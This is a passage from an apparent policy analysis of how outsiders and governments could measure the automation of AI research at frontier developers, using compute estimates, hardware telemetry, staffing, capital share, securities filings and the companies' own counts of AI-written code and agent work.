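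The size of a developer's largest training run can also fall while its models improve. OpenAI historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each full generation of its GPT models as for the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Anyone who judged the company's progress by the size of its runs would have concluded that it was slowing down.

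Training compute thresholds still pick out the most capable models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines whether a developer could get around them by giving a smaller model more inference. The data suggest that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute reach higher scores. The paper also considers whether a developer could use a lot of inference to have one model write high-quality data, then train a better model on it. A threshold may catch the better model once it is large enough, but it won't show how much of the work that produced the model came from AI.

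### Estimates from outside

The best-known public split of a frontier developer's compute covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI built it from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors that September. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also reported $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years." Epoch assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024, bringing its total R&D compute spending to $5 billion.

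On those figures, R&D took nearly three quarters of the compute budget. This share does not depend much on the assumption about years. It would be 77% with three years and 69% if only the reported $1 billion counted. The bigger weaknesses are that the last quarter of 2024 was a projection and that the total probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Estimating the cost of individual runs is harder. For GPT-4.5, Epoch multiplied the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price of a chip-hour ($1.50 to $3). The lowest values give a cost of about $130 million, and the highest give about $1.2 billion. Some of the evidence for the cluster's size came from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona.

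More recent estimates show a different balance between R&D and inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI counts a reported $4.1 billion spent on training models in 2025 as R&D compute. It estimates inference spending at $2.7 billion, based on projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. R&D would then be about 60% of the total.

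OpenAI's falling R&D share doesn't show whether its research became more or less automated, because none of these splits lists internal inference separately. The Anthropic estimate bases its inference figure on the cost of sales, so the compute used to run the company's own agents is either included in the R&D figure or missing.

Other estimates start from physical capacity. OpenAI disclosed that its computing fleet's power capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this into a rise from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would provide the same compute). Compute grew about 17-fold while power grew about 9.5-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt, so an estimate based only on electricity would have understated the growth in compute by almost half.

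Outsiders have less information about other developers. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are 1.6 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, with a range of 1 million to 2.5 million, and 1.2 million for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that these estimates cover the chips a developer uses. The main problem is that these can differ from the chips it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they divide it among their frontier AI teams, cloud customers and other products, and Epoch AI thinks the frontier teams may use less than half of it.

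| Evidence | What outsiders can estimate | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | The world's stock of AI chips and roughly who owns them | Who rents the chips, and for what |
| Power capacity | The size of a fleet, if they know the type of chip | How busy the chips are and what they run |
| Satellite images | The size of a data centre and when it is finished | The tenant's identity and the work inside |
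| Press reports and filings | Spending on R&D compute and on inference | Internal inference as a separate item |

The uncertainty in these totals is far larger than the compute that agents need. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had between 1.25 million and 2.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The width of that range is more than a thousand times the 630 chips that would run 6,300 agents all year. Even if OpenAI had used a hundred times as many agents, the estimate of its fleet would look the same.

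Compute totals are more useful for judging whether extra compute explains faster progress. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute does not explain the acceleration. But training compute is only part of R&D compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Like Cotra, he uses a Cobb-Douglas function, but with a weight of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R&D compute. If both double, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45% of the growth (measured in logarithms).

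Tadepalli's argument is based on Anthropic's incentives. Governments could test it directly with a record of the chip-hours Anthropic used for experiments each quarter. Public estimates can't replace that record. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, but that growth could come from serving customers, running experiments or both.

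### What cloud providers and chips could record

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave hold a second set of records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that providers use their billing records of customers, chips and hours to roughly classify what customers are doing. For example, a customer that rents thousands of chips as a single block for three months appears to be doing a large training run. A provider could refine this guess with technical data from the machines, or ask customers to declare what they are running and check their answers against that data.

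Cloud records have the advantage that the developer doesn't write them, though they are less independent where the developer and the provider are the same company, as at Google. They also identify only the account, so a provider may know that Anthropic rented the chips but not which team used them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it is running, points out that identity checks on hardware cover an account, whereas identity checks on inference can cover each request.

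Traffic patterns might help a provider separate external from internal inference, since customers' requests come from outside the developer's network and an agent's requests may never leave it. The volume of traffic would not reveal much, because ten trillion tokens take up roughly 40 terabytes as plain text, about what an ordinary home internet connection can carry in a year. The number of connections and where they lead would be more informative, but a developer could hide both by sending all its customers' requests through one encrypted gateway.

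Chips could keep records too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters on the chip that count clock cycles or another measure of activity. A secure module on the chip could sign the readings so that a regulator could tell they came from the right hardware and nobody had edited them. The paper also lists signs of a frontier training run: a large number of chips, steady use close to peak speed, and characteristic communication patterns as the chips divide up a model. Network switches could measure some of this without changing the chips. A developer could use confidential computing to prove particular facts about a job without revealing the rest.

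### Telling training from inference

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably classify work on chips as training, inference or unrelated to AI. The best accuracy figure available then was encouraging, but it was for a different task, sorting AI jobs by model architecture. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at this task on data from more than 3,000 jobs at MIT.

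Research since then has addressed the question directly and begun to include developers who try to cheat. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) trains a classifier on hardware signals, using more than 1,400 labelled records and over 100 hours of data. The records come from 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 workloads unrelated to machine learning. The researchers disguised 59 of the training workloads as something else.

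The "zero overhead" in the title matters for monitoring a working data centre. A rival method, WAVE, identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, but it reads 24 detailed counters for each small program on the chip and adds 1,200–5,300% overhead, which no developer would accept on its main cluster.

Measurements of electrical current can also help distinguish training from inference. Training repeatedly processes data and then updates the model's weights, whereas inference does not update them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) looks for these updates in the current, averaged over half-millisecond slices, where an update can appear as a brief dip. If the paper's classifier labels a recording as inference but the recording contains a deep enough dip, a further rule changes the label to training.

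The researchers tested 17 models, with ten recordings of each model for each type of work, and tried several disguises, including throttling the chips and diluting the training with inference. A single training update could remain visible even when surrounded by inference. The results call for some caution because the researchers set the threshold for a "deep" dip so that it produced no false alarms on their own undisguised recordings, and new hardware or software could behave differently. Much of the training was also fine-tuning, in which someone adjusts an existing model, and this is very different from a training run across tens of thousands of chips.

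A government that uses a classifier to estimate how a developer divides its compute needs to correct the results, even if the classifier is good. Suppose 10% of jobs are training and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both training and other jobs. It would label 14% of all jobs as training, 9.5% correctly and 4.5% wrongly. The government could correct this figure if it knew the error rates, but they might change whenever the developer bought new chips or rewrote its software.

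The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that classification can currently separate the two, but only as long as their signatures differ, and those signatures may become more alike. Reinforcement learning, for example, alternates long stretches of inference with short updates. A monitor could correctly label the whole job as training and still not know how much of it was spent generating text.

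To detect automation, governments would need to distinguish internal from external inference, rather than training from inference. An agent debugging a training script and an agent debugging a customer's website can use the same model on the same chips, and power draw and hardware counters would show no systematic difference between them.

### Whether an agent or a person ran the experiment

Experiments present the same problem. A researcher might want to know whether a different learning rate improves a small model, so she writes a short script and requests 64 chips for six hours. Her colleague asks an agent the same question, and the agent writes an equivalent script and requests the same chips. The hardware carries out the same operations in both cases, so no meter on a chip could show whether a person or an agent wrote the script.

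The agent's work appears in the inference records, but it uses little compute. If the agent reads and writes a million tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. An experiment of 10²³ FLOP uses 500,000 times as much. If a company handed such experiments over to agents entirely, the split of its compute between experiments and internal inference would barely change.

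The job scheduler might help, because it records which account submitted each job. An agent with its own account would be easy to count, but agents often use the credentials of the person who started them, and their jobs are then recorded under that person's name. Timing offers some clues, since a person is unlikely to submit a new and carefully adjusted experiment every ten minutes through the night. However, researchers have long used simple scripts without AI to launch hundreds of variants overnight.

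A more reliable method is to connect the two sets of records. If every job submitted by an agent carried the identifier of the agent's session, a developer could add up the chip-hours that agents had started and report them as a share of the total for all experiments. This would take a modest change to the software. The scheduler would store the same identifier whether a researcher had given the agent a detailed plan or a single vague sentence, so someone would have to read the session to find out how much the researcher had specified.

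Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, partly so that they can monitor measures such as compute allocation. With that access, they could draw a random sample of experiments, trace each one back to the request that started it, and judge how much of the idea and design came from a person.

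## Headcount, payroll and company accounts

Few outsiders will get the access needed to trace an experiment back to whoever designed it. Staff numbers and spending are easier to obtain, because every company already keeps them for payroll, budgets and tax. But a developer could automate most of its research without employing fewer researchers or spending a larger share of its research budget on compute, which are the changes one would expect automation to bring.

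### Why hiring can rise as AI takes over

Chan and colleagues propose counting AI researchers by team and seniority. They would leave out legal, marketing and other business staff, and anyone who builds products on top of existing models. If this count fell, a few people with AI could be doing the work of many.

But people can become more valuable as AI improves, as long as the research still needs them. Chan and colleagues take this argument from the economists Gans and Goldfarb. The hypothetical developer in this table finds more projects worth running as AI makes each one cheaper.

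| AI's share of each project | Projects per researcher per year | Projects worth running | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 400 | 100 |
| Half | 8 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 90% | 40 | 8,000 | 200 |
| All | No limit | As many as the chips allow | 0 |

When AI does nine tenths of the work, the company employs twice as many researchers as it did at the start. The company stops needing them only when AI can also do the last tenth, which might be choosing what to study. Headcount data would show steady growth until then.

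If the company instead had only enough chips for 600 projects a year, it would need 75 researchers once AI did half of each project, and 15 once it did 90%. The technology is the same, but this time headcount falls. The trend in headcount therefore depends heavily on how much more research the company can run. Chan and colleagues add that funding cycles, the labour market and changes of strategy also affect it.

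The mix of staff may be more informative than the total. If agents take over the coding and debugging that junior researchers used to do, a developer might stop hiring juniors while still competing hard for people who can pick good experiments. Figures by team would also show whether anyone is left to check the agents' work. If a company moved 50 engineers from writing training code to reviewing it, its headcount would stay the same, but it would have more capacity for oversight than if it had dismissed them.

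Chan and colleagues also suggest measuring how much researchers' performance varies, since powerful tools might widen the gap between people who use them well and those who don't. But performance is hard to measure. Salaries partly reflect what rivals are offering, and counting code contributions makes little sense when agents write most of the code. The compute that managers allot to each researcher is probably a better guide to whose ideas they trust, but some kinds of research need more chips than others.

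Headcount may be most useful for interpreting other evidence. For example, Cotra attributes a ninefold rise in labour to AI, but that figure holds only if Anthropic's hiring kept to its old trend. If the company had 1.5 times as many researchers as that trend would give, AI would account for only a sixfold rise. A quarterly count of researchers would show whether hiring had stayed on trend.

### What outsiders know about hiring

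Anthropic's total staff grew from fewer than 200 in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later, according to Fortune. Its staff were already using AI to write code in those years, so early automation did not stop the company hiring.

The figures are a poor measure of growth in research staff, because Anthropic was also recruiting large numbers of salespeople, support engineers and marketing staff. If 100 of the original 200 employees were researchers, the published totals would fit either 500 researchers among the later 2,300, a fivefold increase, or 1,000, a tenfold increase. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts had the same weakness.

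Outsiders can try to count a developer's researchers by finding people on professional networks such as LinkedIn who name it as their current employer, then sorting them by job title. Job postings are another source, since they usually name the team, though profiles and postings each have their own errors.

| Source | What it measures | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements | Total employees, usually as a round number | Irregular dates; all kinds of staff together; contractors may or may not count |
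| Professional-network profiles | People who say they work there, by title | Out-of-date or missing profiles; vague titles such as "member of technical staff" |
| Job postings | Roles the company wants to fill | One advertisement can cover several hires or none; no record of departures |

People who lose a job may be slow to update their LinkedIn profiles, so a wave of departures could take months to appear there. Job postings should react sooner, because a company can stop recruiting before it cuts any staff. But a drop in postings could result from a shortage of money as easily as from automation. A developer that hires through personal contacts or buys start-ups may also post very few jobs.

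A government with legal powers could avoid most of this by asking for payroll records. Chan and colleagues note that human resources departments already hold staff numbers by role and pay. Companies might object to sharing individual salaries because doing so could cause friction among staff and draw public criticism, but they could report the number of staff by team and grade without disclosing salaries.

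### Capital share

If agents take over work from people, money should move from salaries to the chips that run the agents. Chan and colleagues propose tracking this with the capital share, the percentage of R&D spending that goes to compute:

Capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

Total R&D spending includes labour, compute and all other R&D costs. Companies already calculate these costs for budgets and tax, and using standard tax definitions would make it easier to compare developers.

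Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on R&D in one year, including $8 billion on compute, so its capital share is 80%. The next year it spends $23 billion, including $20 billion on compute, and the share rises to 87%. The table shows two ways this could happen, in billions of dollars.

| Spending | Year 1 | Year 2, with more agents | Year 2, with one larger training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (internal inference) | 1 | 7 | 1 |
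| Experiments | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Large training runs | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Staff and other costs | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **10** | **23** | **23** |
| **Capital share** | **80%** | **87%** | **87%** |

The capital share alone does not show whether a developer has handed a great deal of research to AI agents or has spent an extra $12 billion on one training run and otherwise works as before. Spending on internal inference distinguishes the two cases, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading the capital share together with the split of compute by use.

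Prices can also change the capital share. If a chip shortage doubled the price of compute, the first year's research would need $16 billion of compute instead of $8 billion, and the capital share would rise to 89% even though the research was the same. This would be easy to spot if the developer reported chip-hours along with dollars. Wasted compute also raises the share, and it could not be identified from the accounts.

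Automation can also leave the capital share unchanged. While researchers are the bottleneck, rivals have good reason to bid up their pay. If staff and other costs in the case with more agents rose to $5 billion instead of $3 billion, compute would be $20 billion out of $25 billion, or 80% again. The same bottleneck could therefore keep headcount up and the capital share down, and a government that tracked only these two figures might miss the automation.

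When the capital share is already high, even a real shift can look small. If the share rises from 80% to 87%, compute spending per dollar of other costs rises from $4 to about $6.70. A capital share close to 100% would not mean that AI research no longer needed people, since people would still make the chips and build the data centres. Chan and colleagues mention a broader version by Trammell, the network-adjusted capital share, which measures how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain.

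### Accounts that companies publish under legal liability

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the final version misstates or omits a fact that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable. A developer therefore has a much stronger reason to be careful in this filing than in a blog post or an interview.

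Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and an amended version on 2 November. The cover of *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) carries a notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate, and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence. The accounts for the first nine months of 2026 are also unaudited, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The threat of a lawsuit is therefore the main reason to trust the most recent figures.

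Compute is the most relevant cost for monitoring. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Personnel cost $3.15 billion. Such figures should not be used to calculate a capital share, as the result of doing so shows. Total operating expenses in the table are revenue plus the operating loss, in billions of dollars.

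| Anthropic, whole company | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 0.69 |
| Total operating expenses | 3.30 | 16.98 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Compute as a share of expenses | 71% | 53% |

Compute's share of Anthropic's costs fell by 18 percentage points in a year when Claude came to write most of the company's code. Spending on compute grew nearly fourfold, but other spending grew about eightfold. The decline has nothing to do with people taking research back from AI, because the costs cover the whole company, including the chips that serve customers and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026.

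The personnel figure is just as hard to interpret. It covers salespeople as well as researchers, and it can grow because a company hires more staff, raises pay or grants shares at a higher valuation. The effect of share valuation could be large at Anthropic. The company's adjusted operating result for the half-year, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash donations, was $2.3 billion better than its ordinary one.

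Quarterly figures give more detail on timing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the cost of compute at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter, so the cost rose by roughly two thirds in three months. Anthropic also publishes a "compute efficiency" ratio, which is revenue divided by compute costs. It rose from about 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Investors can use the ratio to see whether sales are growing faster than the company's largest expense. It can't show whether research is being automated, because higher prices for customers would raise it and a burst of research would lower it.

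In the third quarter, revenue reached $17.0 billion, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed this mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for its donation matching programme and $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Some of the increase in spending therefore reflects higher prices, as in the invented chip shortage. The spending also suggests that Anthropic was short of compute that quarter and willing to pay a premium for it, but it doesn't show whether researchers or customers needed the compute.

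That distinction matters for the dispute over what caused Anthropic's faster progress. The amended filing has quarterly tables from the start of 2025 to September 2026. The year in which METR found that progress had roughly doubled began in October 2025, so the tables cover all of that year and the three quarters before it. If they listed research compute separately, outsiders could check whether it had grown unusually fast. Total compute costs can't show this when revenue has risen 14-fold in a year.

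### Commitments of $895 billion

Anthropic has purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo reports that the company will spend this money over the next two decades. At the second quarter's rate of $5.6 billion a quarter, spending it would take 40 years.

The first version of the filing left the total blank after the words "more than $", according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. In the week between the two versions, the amount Anthropic owes Google for cloud services rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. One equipment lease commits the company to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

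These commitments are good evidence that Anthropic expects to use vastly more compute, but weaker evidence of how much it will use. Tully examined seven infrastructure agreements worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value, or about $441 billion. Anthropic could still pay for chips that sit idle, and chips could arrive later than it wants because the contracts do not guarantee delivery on its preferred schedule. The commitments would also look much the same whether the company planned to run a million research agents or serve many more customers.

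### The statement about dramatic acceleration

In the amended filing, Anthropic also added a warning to investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. It based the warning on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models.

Companies have a strong incentive to list every conceivable danger in the risk section, because an investor who was warned has less to sue over. A cautious lawyer might therefore include a sentence like this even if the threshold were some way off. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to present its research as highly automated. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the first version of the filing, reports that the central business plan is "closing the loop," meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic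 maintains it will lose to its rivals without it.

But the sentence is too specific to be routine. Anthropic added it only a week after the first version, and it names a threshold in the company's own safety policy that would bring extra safety obligations if met. Having published it, the company would also find it awkward to tell a government later that it had seen no sign of acceleration. Anthropic's own estimates were probably close to the threshold by early November.

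The sentence gives no measured rate of progress and does not separate what Anthropic has already observed from what it expects of future models. Cotra, who thinks the company has already crossed the threshold, could not use it to test her view. A government could ask for the estimates behind the sentence, and Anthropic would find it hard to deny having them because it has told investors that they exist.

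### What filings leave out

Securities rules exist to protect investors, who can value a company without knowing whether people or AI agents design its experiments. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total R&D costs, which are the denominator of the capital share. They do not require it to disclose how much of that it spent on compute, separate figures for internal inference, or the number of researchers on each team. Outsiders have some figures on AI-written code at Anthropic, but must otherwise use costs for the whole business to infer how much research AI agents do there.

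Anthropic's accounts also have very little history to compare with, because the company had never filed periodic reports with the SEC before its S-1. A company whose shares trade publicly must file accounts every quarter, so the series will become more useful over time as long as the company keeps the same cost categories.

Most other frontier developers publish even less about their AI research. OpenAI is still private, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that its listing is now expected in 2027. Until it files publicly, outsiders depend on leaks to the press, such as the investor documents behind Epoch AI's estimate of its 2024 compute budget. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to listed companies, but the accounts cover the whole group, which makes most of its money from advertising. SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, develops the Grok models alongside its rockets and satellites.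 Privately held Chinese developers such as DeepSeek file nothing with the SEC.

A developer's suppliers sometimes publish information that the developer has not disclosed. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces Anthropic's compute purchases through its suppliers' filings. SpaceX's prospectus records a cloud agreement with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month, running to May 2029, for capacity at two clusters of data centres. At the full rate that is $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to two thirds of Anthropic's total compute spending in the second quarter of 2026.

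This method works best for smaller deals. Anthropic's two largest, with Google and Amazon, are harder to find because each supplier includes the deal in a much bigger total. Google's cloud backlog, for example, is hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a contract for up to a million chips does not appear as a separate item.

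## Counts of research work done by AI

Developers can directly count the research work that AI does, while anyone working from their financial accounts has to infer it from costs. Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published several such counts. They are the most direct public evidence of AI research automation, but the companies choose what to count and often use their own models to do the counting.

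### Code written by AI

Programmers save their changes in batches called commits and merge them into a shared codebase, usually after a review. A coding agent can label each commit it writes, so the company can trace every merged line to its commit and work out what share came from AI. This estimate may be too low if engineers copy code from a chat window and commit it without a label, or too high if an engineer rewrites half of an agent's code before committing it and the label covers her half too.

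| Company | Period | AI's share | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Lines merged into the production codebase |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged into the production codebase |
| Anthropic (leaders' estimate) | By June 2026 | 90% or more | Also scripts and experimental code |
| Google | Early 2026 | 50% | New code at Google |

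Claude's share of code at Anthropic was tiny until the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative, because its labelling has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from ordinary software that generates code automatically. Its leaders' higher estimate is compatible with the 80% figure, since scripts and experimental code often never reach the production codebase. The two figures are easy to confuse, and The Decoder's headline about Anthropic's June report gave the share as over 90%.

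Chan and colleagues take the Google figure from its parent company, Alphabet. Google also writes software for search, advertising and phones, so the figure is a poor guide to how much AI contributes to AI research.

Even if everyone agrees on which lines AI wrote, AI's share of the code depends on how one adds them up. Suppose a team merges three changes in a week: 1,700 lines of tests that an agent wrote, 200 lines that a researcher wrote by hand for a new training method, and 100 lines that an agent drafted, half of which an engineer rewrote.

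| Way of counting | AI's share |
|---|---|
| All merged lines | 88% |
| Changes that contain any AI-written code | 67% |
| Changes that AI wrote entirely | 33% |
| Merged lines other than tests | 17% |

Anthropic's June report also contains the eightfold rise in the code that each engineer merges per day, which compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. (The same report elsewhere gives the comparison period as 2021–2025, although output was already climbing in 2025.)

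When output grows this much, AI's share of it is a poor measure of how much work people have stopped doing. If an engineer still writes as much code by hand as in 2024, but agents raise her total output eightfold, AI's share would be 87.5% even though she has given up none of her old coding. At 40 times the old output, it would be 97.5%.

The same arithmetic supports Anthropic's view that its 80% figure is conservative. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of eight times as much code as an engineer merged in 2024, the other 20% would be 1.6 times that engineer's 2024 total. People are unlikely to be typing more code than they did then, especially since one Anthropic employee had gone about five months without writing any. Either Claude's true share is well above 80%, or ordinary software generated much of the rest.

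Lines of code also differ in value. Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. A post on Redwood Research's blog offers the guess that engineers who have AI write 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code easy to produce.

Some of the extra code is useful but would not have been worth a person's time. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would otherwise not have happened, so the estimate should not be counted as four years of labour saved. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects more broadly that the fraction of work done by AI does not reflect how AI changes which work a company does.

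### Work led by AI

Much of the training loop produces no code, so a broader count has to start with a list of research tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running jobs, analysing results and communicating them. The list is modelled on O\*NET, an American database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement.

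Anthropic used this scale for the 26% figure it published in September 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings.

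In August, Claude led (level 4 on the scale) about 26% of the research and development work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4, AI completes most of it from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. A researcher might write two sentences asking an agent to find out why a training run is unstable, then redirect it twice in three hours. Raters could disagree about whether this is close direction (level 3) or supervision (level 4). Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective.

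The percentage is also very sensitive to where the boundary lies. If every task scored 3.4 on a finer scale, all of them would round to level 3, and a slight improvement in agents that moved every task to 3.6 would raise the share of work led by AI from zero to 100%. At Anthropic, roughly two thirds of the work was at level 3 in August, so a fairly small improvement could produce another large jump. The rise since February is good evidence that Claude was doing more of the work, but it does not mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much. Monthly figures for every level would be more useful than the share above one boundary.

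Counting research work also requires deciding how much weight to give each task. Fixing a broken script may happen thousands of times a month, and choosing the design of the next model perhaps once. Weighting tasks by frequency would give the design choice almost no weight, while weighting all kinds of task equally would give it the same weight as fixing scripts. Neither method reflects how much each task matters to progress. The list of tasks also needs regular updates, because AI may do research without some of the steps that people need. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise results, which AI systems might replace with another way of communicating.

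"Led by AI" also combines planning with execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude could come to lead far more tasks in Epoch AI's sense without choosing more of the goals.

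The Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), notes that outsiders could verify the index only with a common method and a check on the judge by a third party or another company's model. Evaluators could run a modest version of this check with few resources. They could pick a few hundred tasks at random, have people and a rival company's model rate them from the same records, and publish how often the raters disagreed. Without such a check, outsiders cannot tell whether a change in the index comes from the work or from a new version of the judge.

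Anthropic reported that in one week in July 2026, safety research used about 6% of all its R&D compute but 12% of its compute for AI-led R&D. AI-led work's share of compute was therefore twice as high in safety research as in R&D overall. Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, so a different boundary between the two could change the comparison.

### Agent hours, tokens and completed tasks

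OpenAI mostly measures how much its staff use agents. The September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than people's total working time.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, spread over agents that often run at the same time. Fortune (2026) described it as "more than three days of research output" per human day. That is a mistake because the figure measures runtime, and an agent that spends six hours on a failed repair adds six times as much runtime as one that succeeds in an hour. The count can also understate output, since agents could do the same research in half as many agent-workdays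 if OpenAI switched to a model that worked twice as fast.

The ratio also uses a broad count of humans: OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A company that counted only people who run experiments would get a higher ratio with the same agents.

Token counts measure how much text and code AI agents produce. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team from OpenAI and several universities, found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Much of the increase reflects a low starting point, since the median researcher still made only modest use of coding agents at the beginning of 2026. OpenAI also does not cap its staff's use of AI, so they have little reason to use fewer tokens.

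OpenAI reports that median token use rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal work. Rapid growth in token use is therefore not specific to AI research. A government that saw only the company's total could not tell that use grew fastest in research.

OpenAI also measures agent use in dollars, at the prices it charges customers. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. By November, the heaviest users used about $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. These figures are easy to compare with salaries, but a price cut would lower them even if agents did the same amount of work.

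OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by task, using Epoch AI's task list. In January 2026 most went to code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. That fits OpenAI's account that people still set its priorities. However, tokens are a bad measure of influence over decisions, because a program can take thousands of tokens while an instruction like "stop this run and try the other dataset" takes about ten.

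Counts of completed tasks come closer to measuring research output. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and excludes uncertain outcomes. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Udinmwen reports that by November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference systems, a difference that an average across all tasks would hide.

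Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they are likely to give agents harder work as the agents improve. Success rates could then stay flat while AI takes over more of the training loop. The rates could also rise because staff learn which requests to avoid.

The companies' success rates are not comparable. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Its judge, another copy of Claude, requires that the agent succeed without corrections. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person. Longer tasks are not necessarily more open-ended, since an eight-hour job can be routine and a 20-minute question completely open-ended. The gap between Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% therefore does not show which company has automated more of its research.

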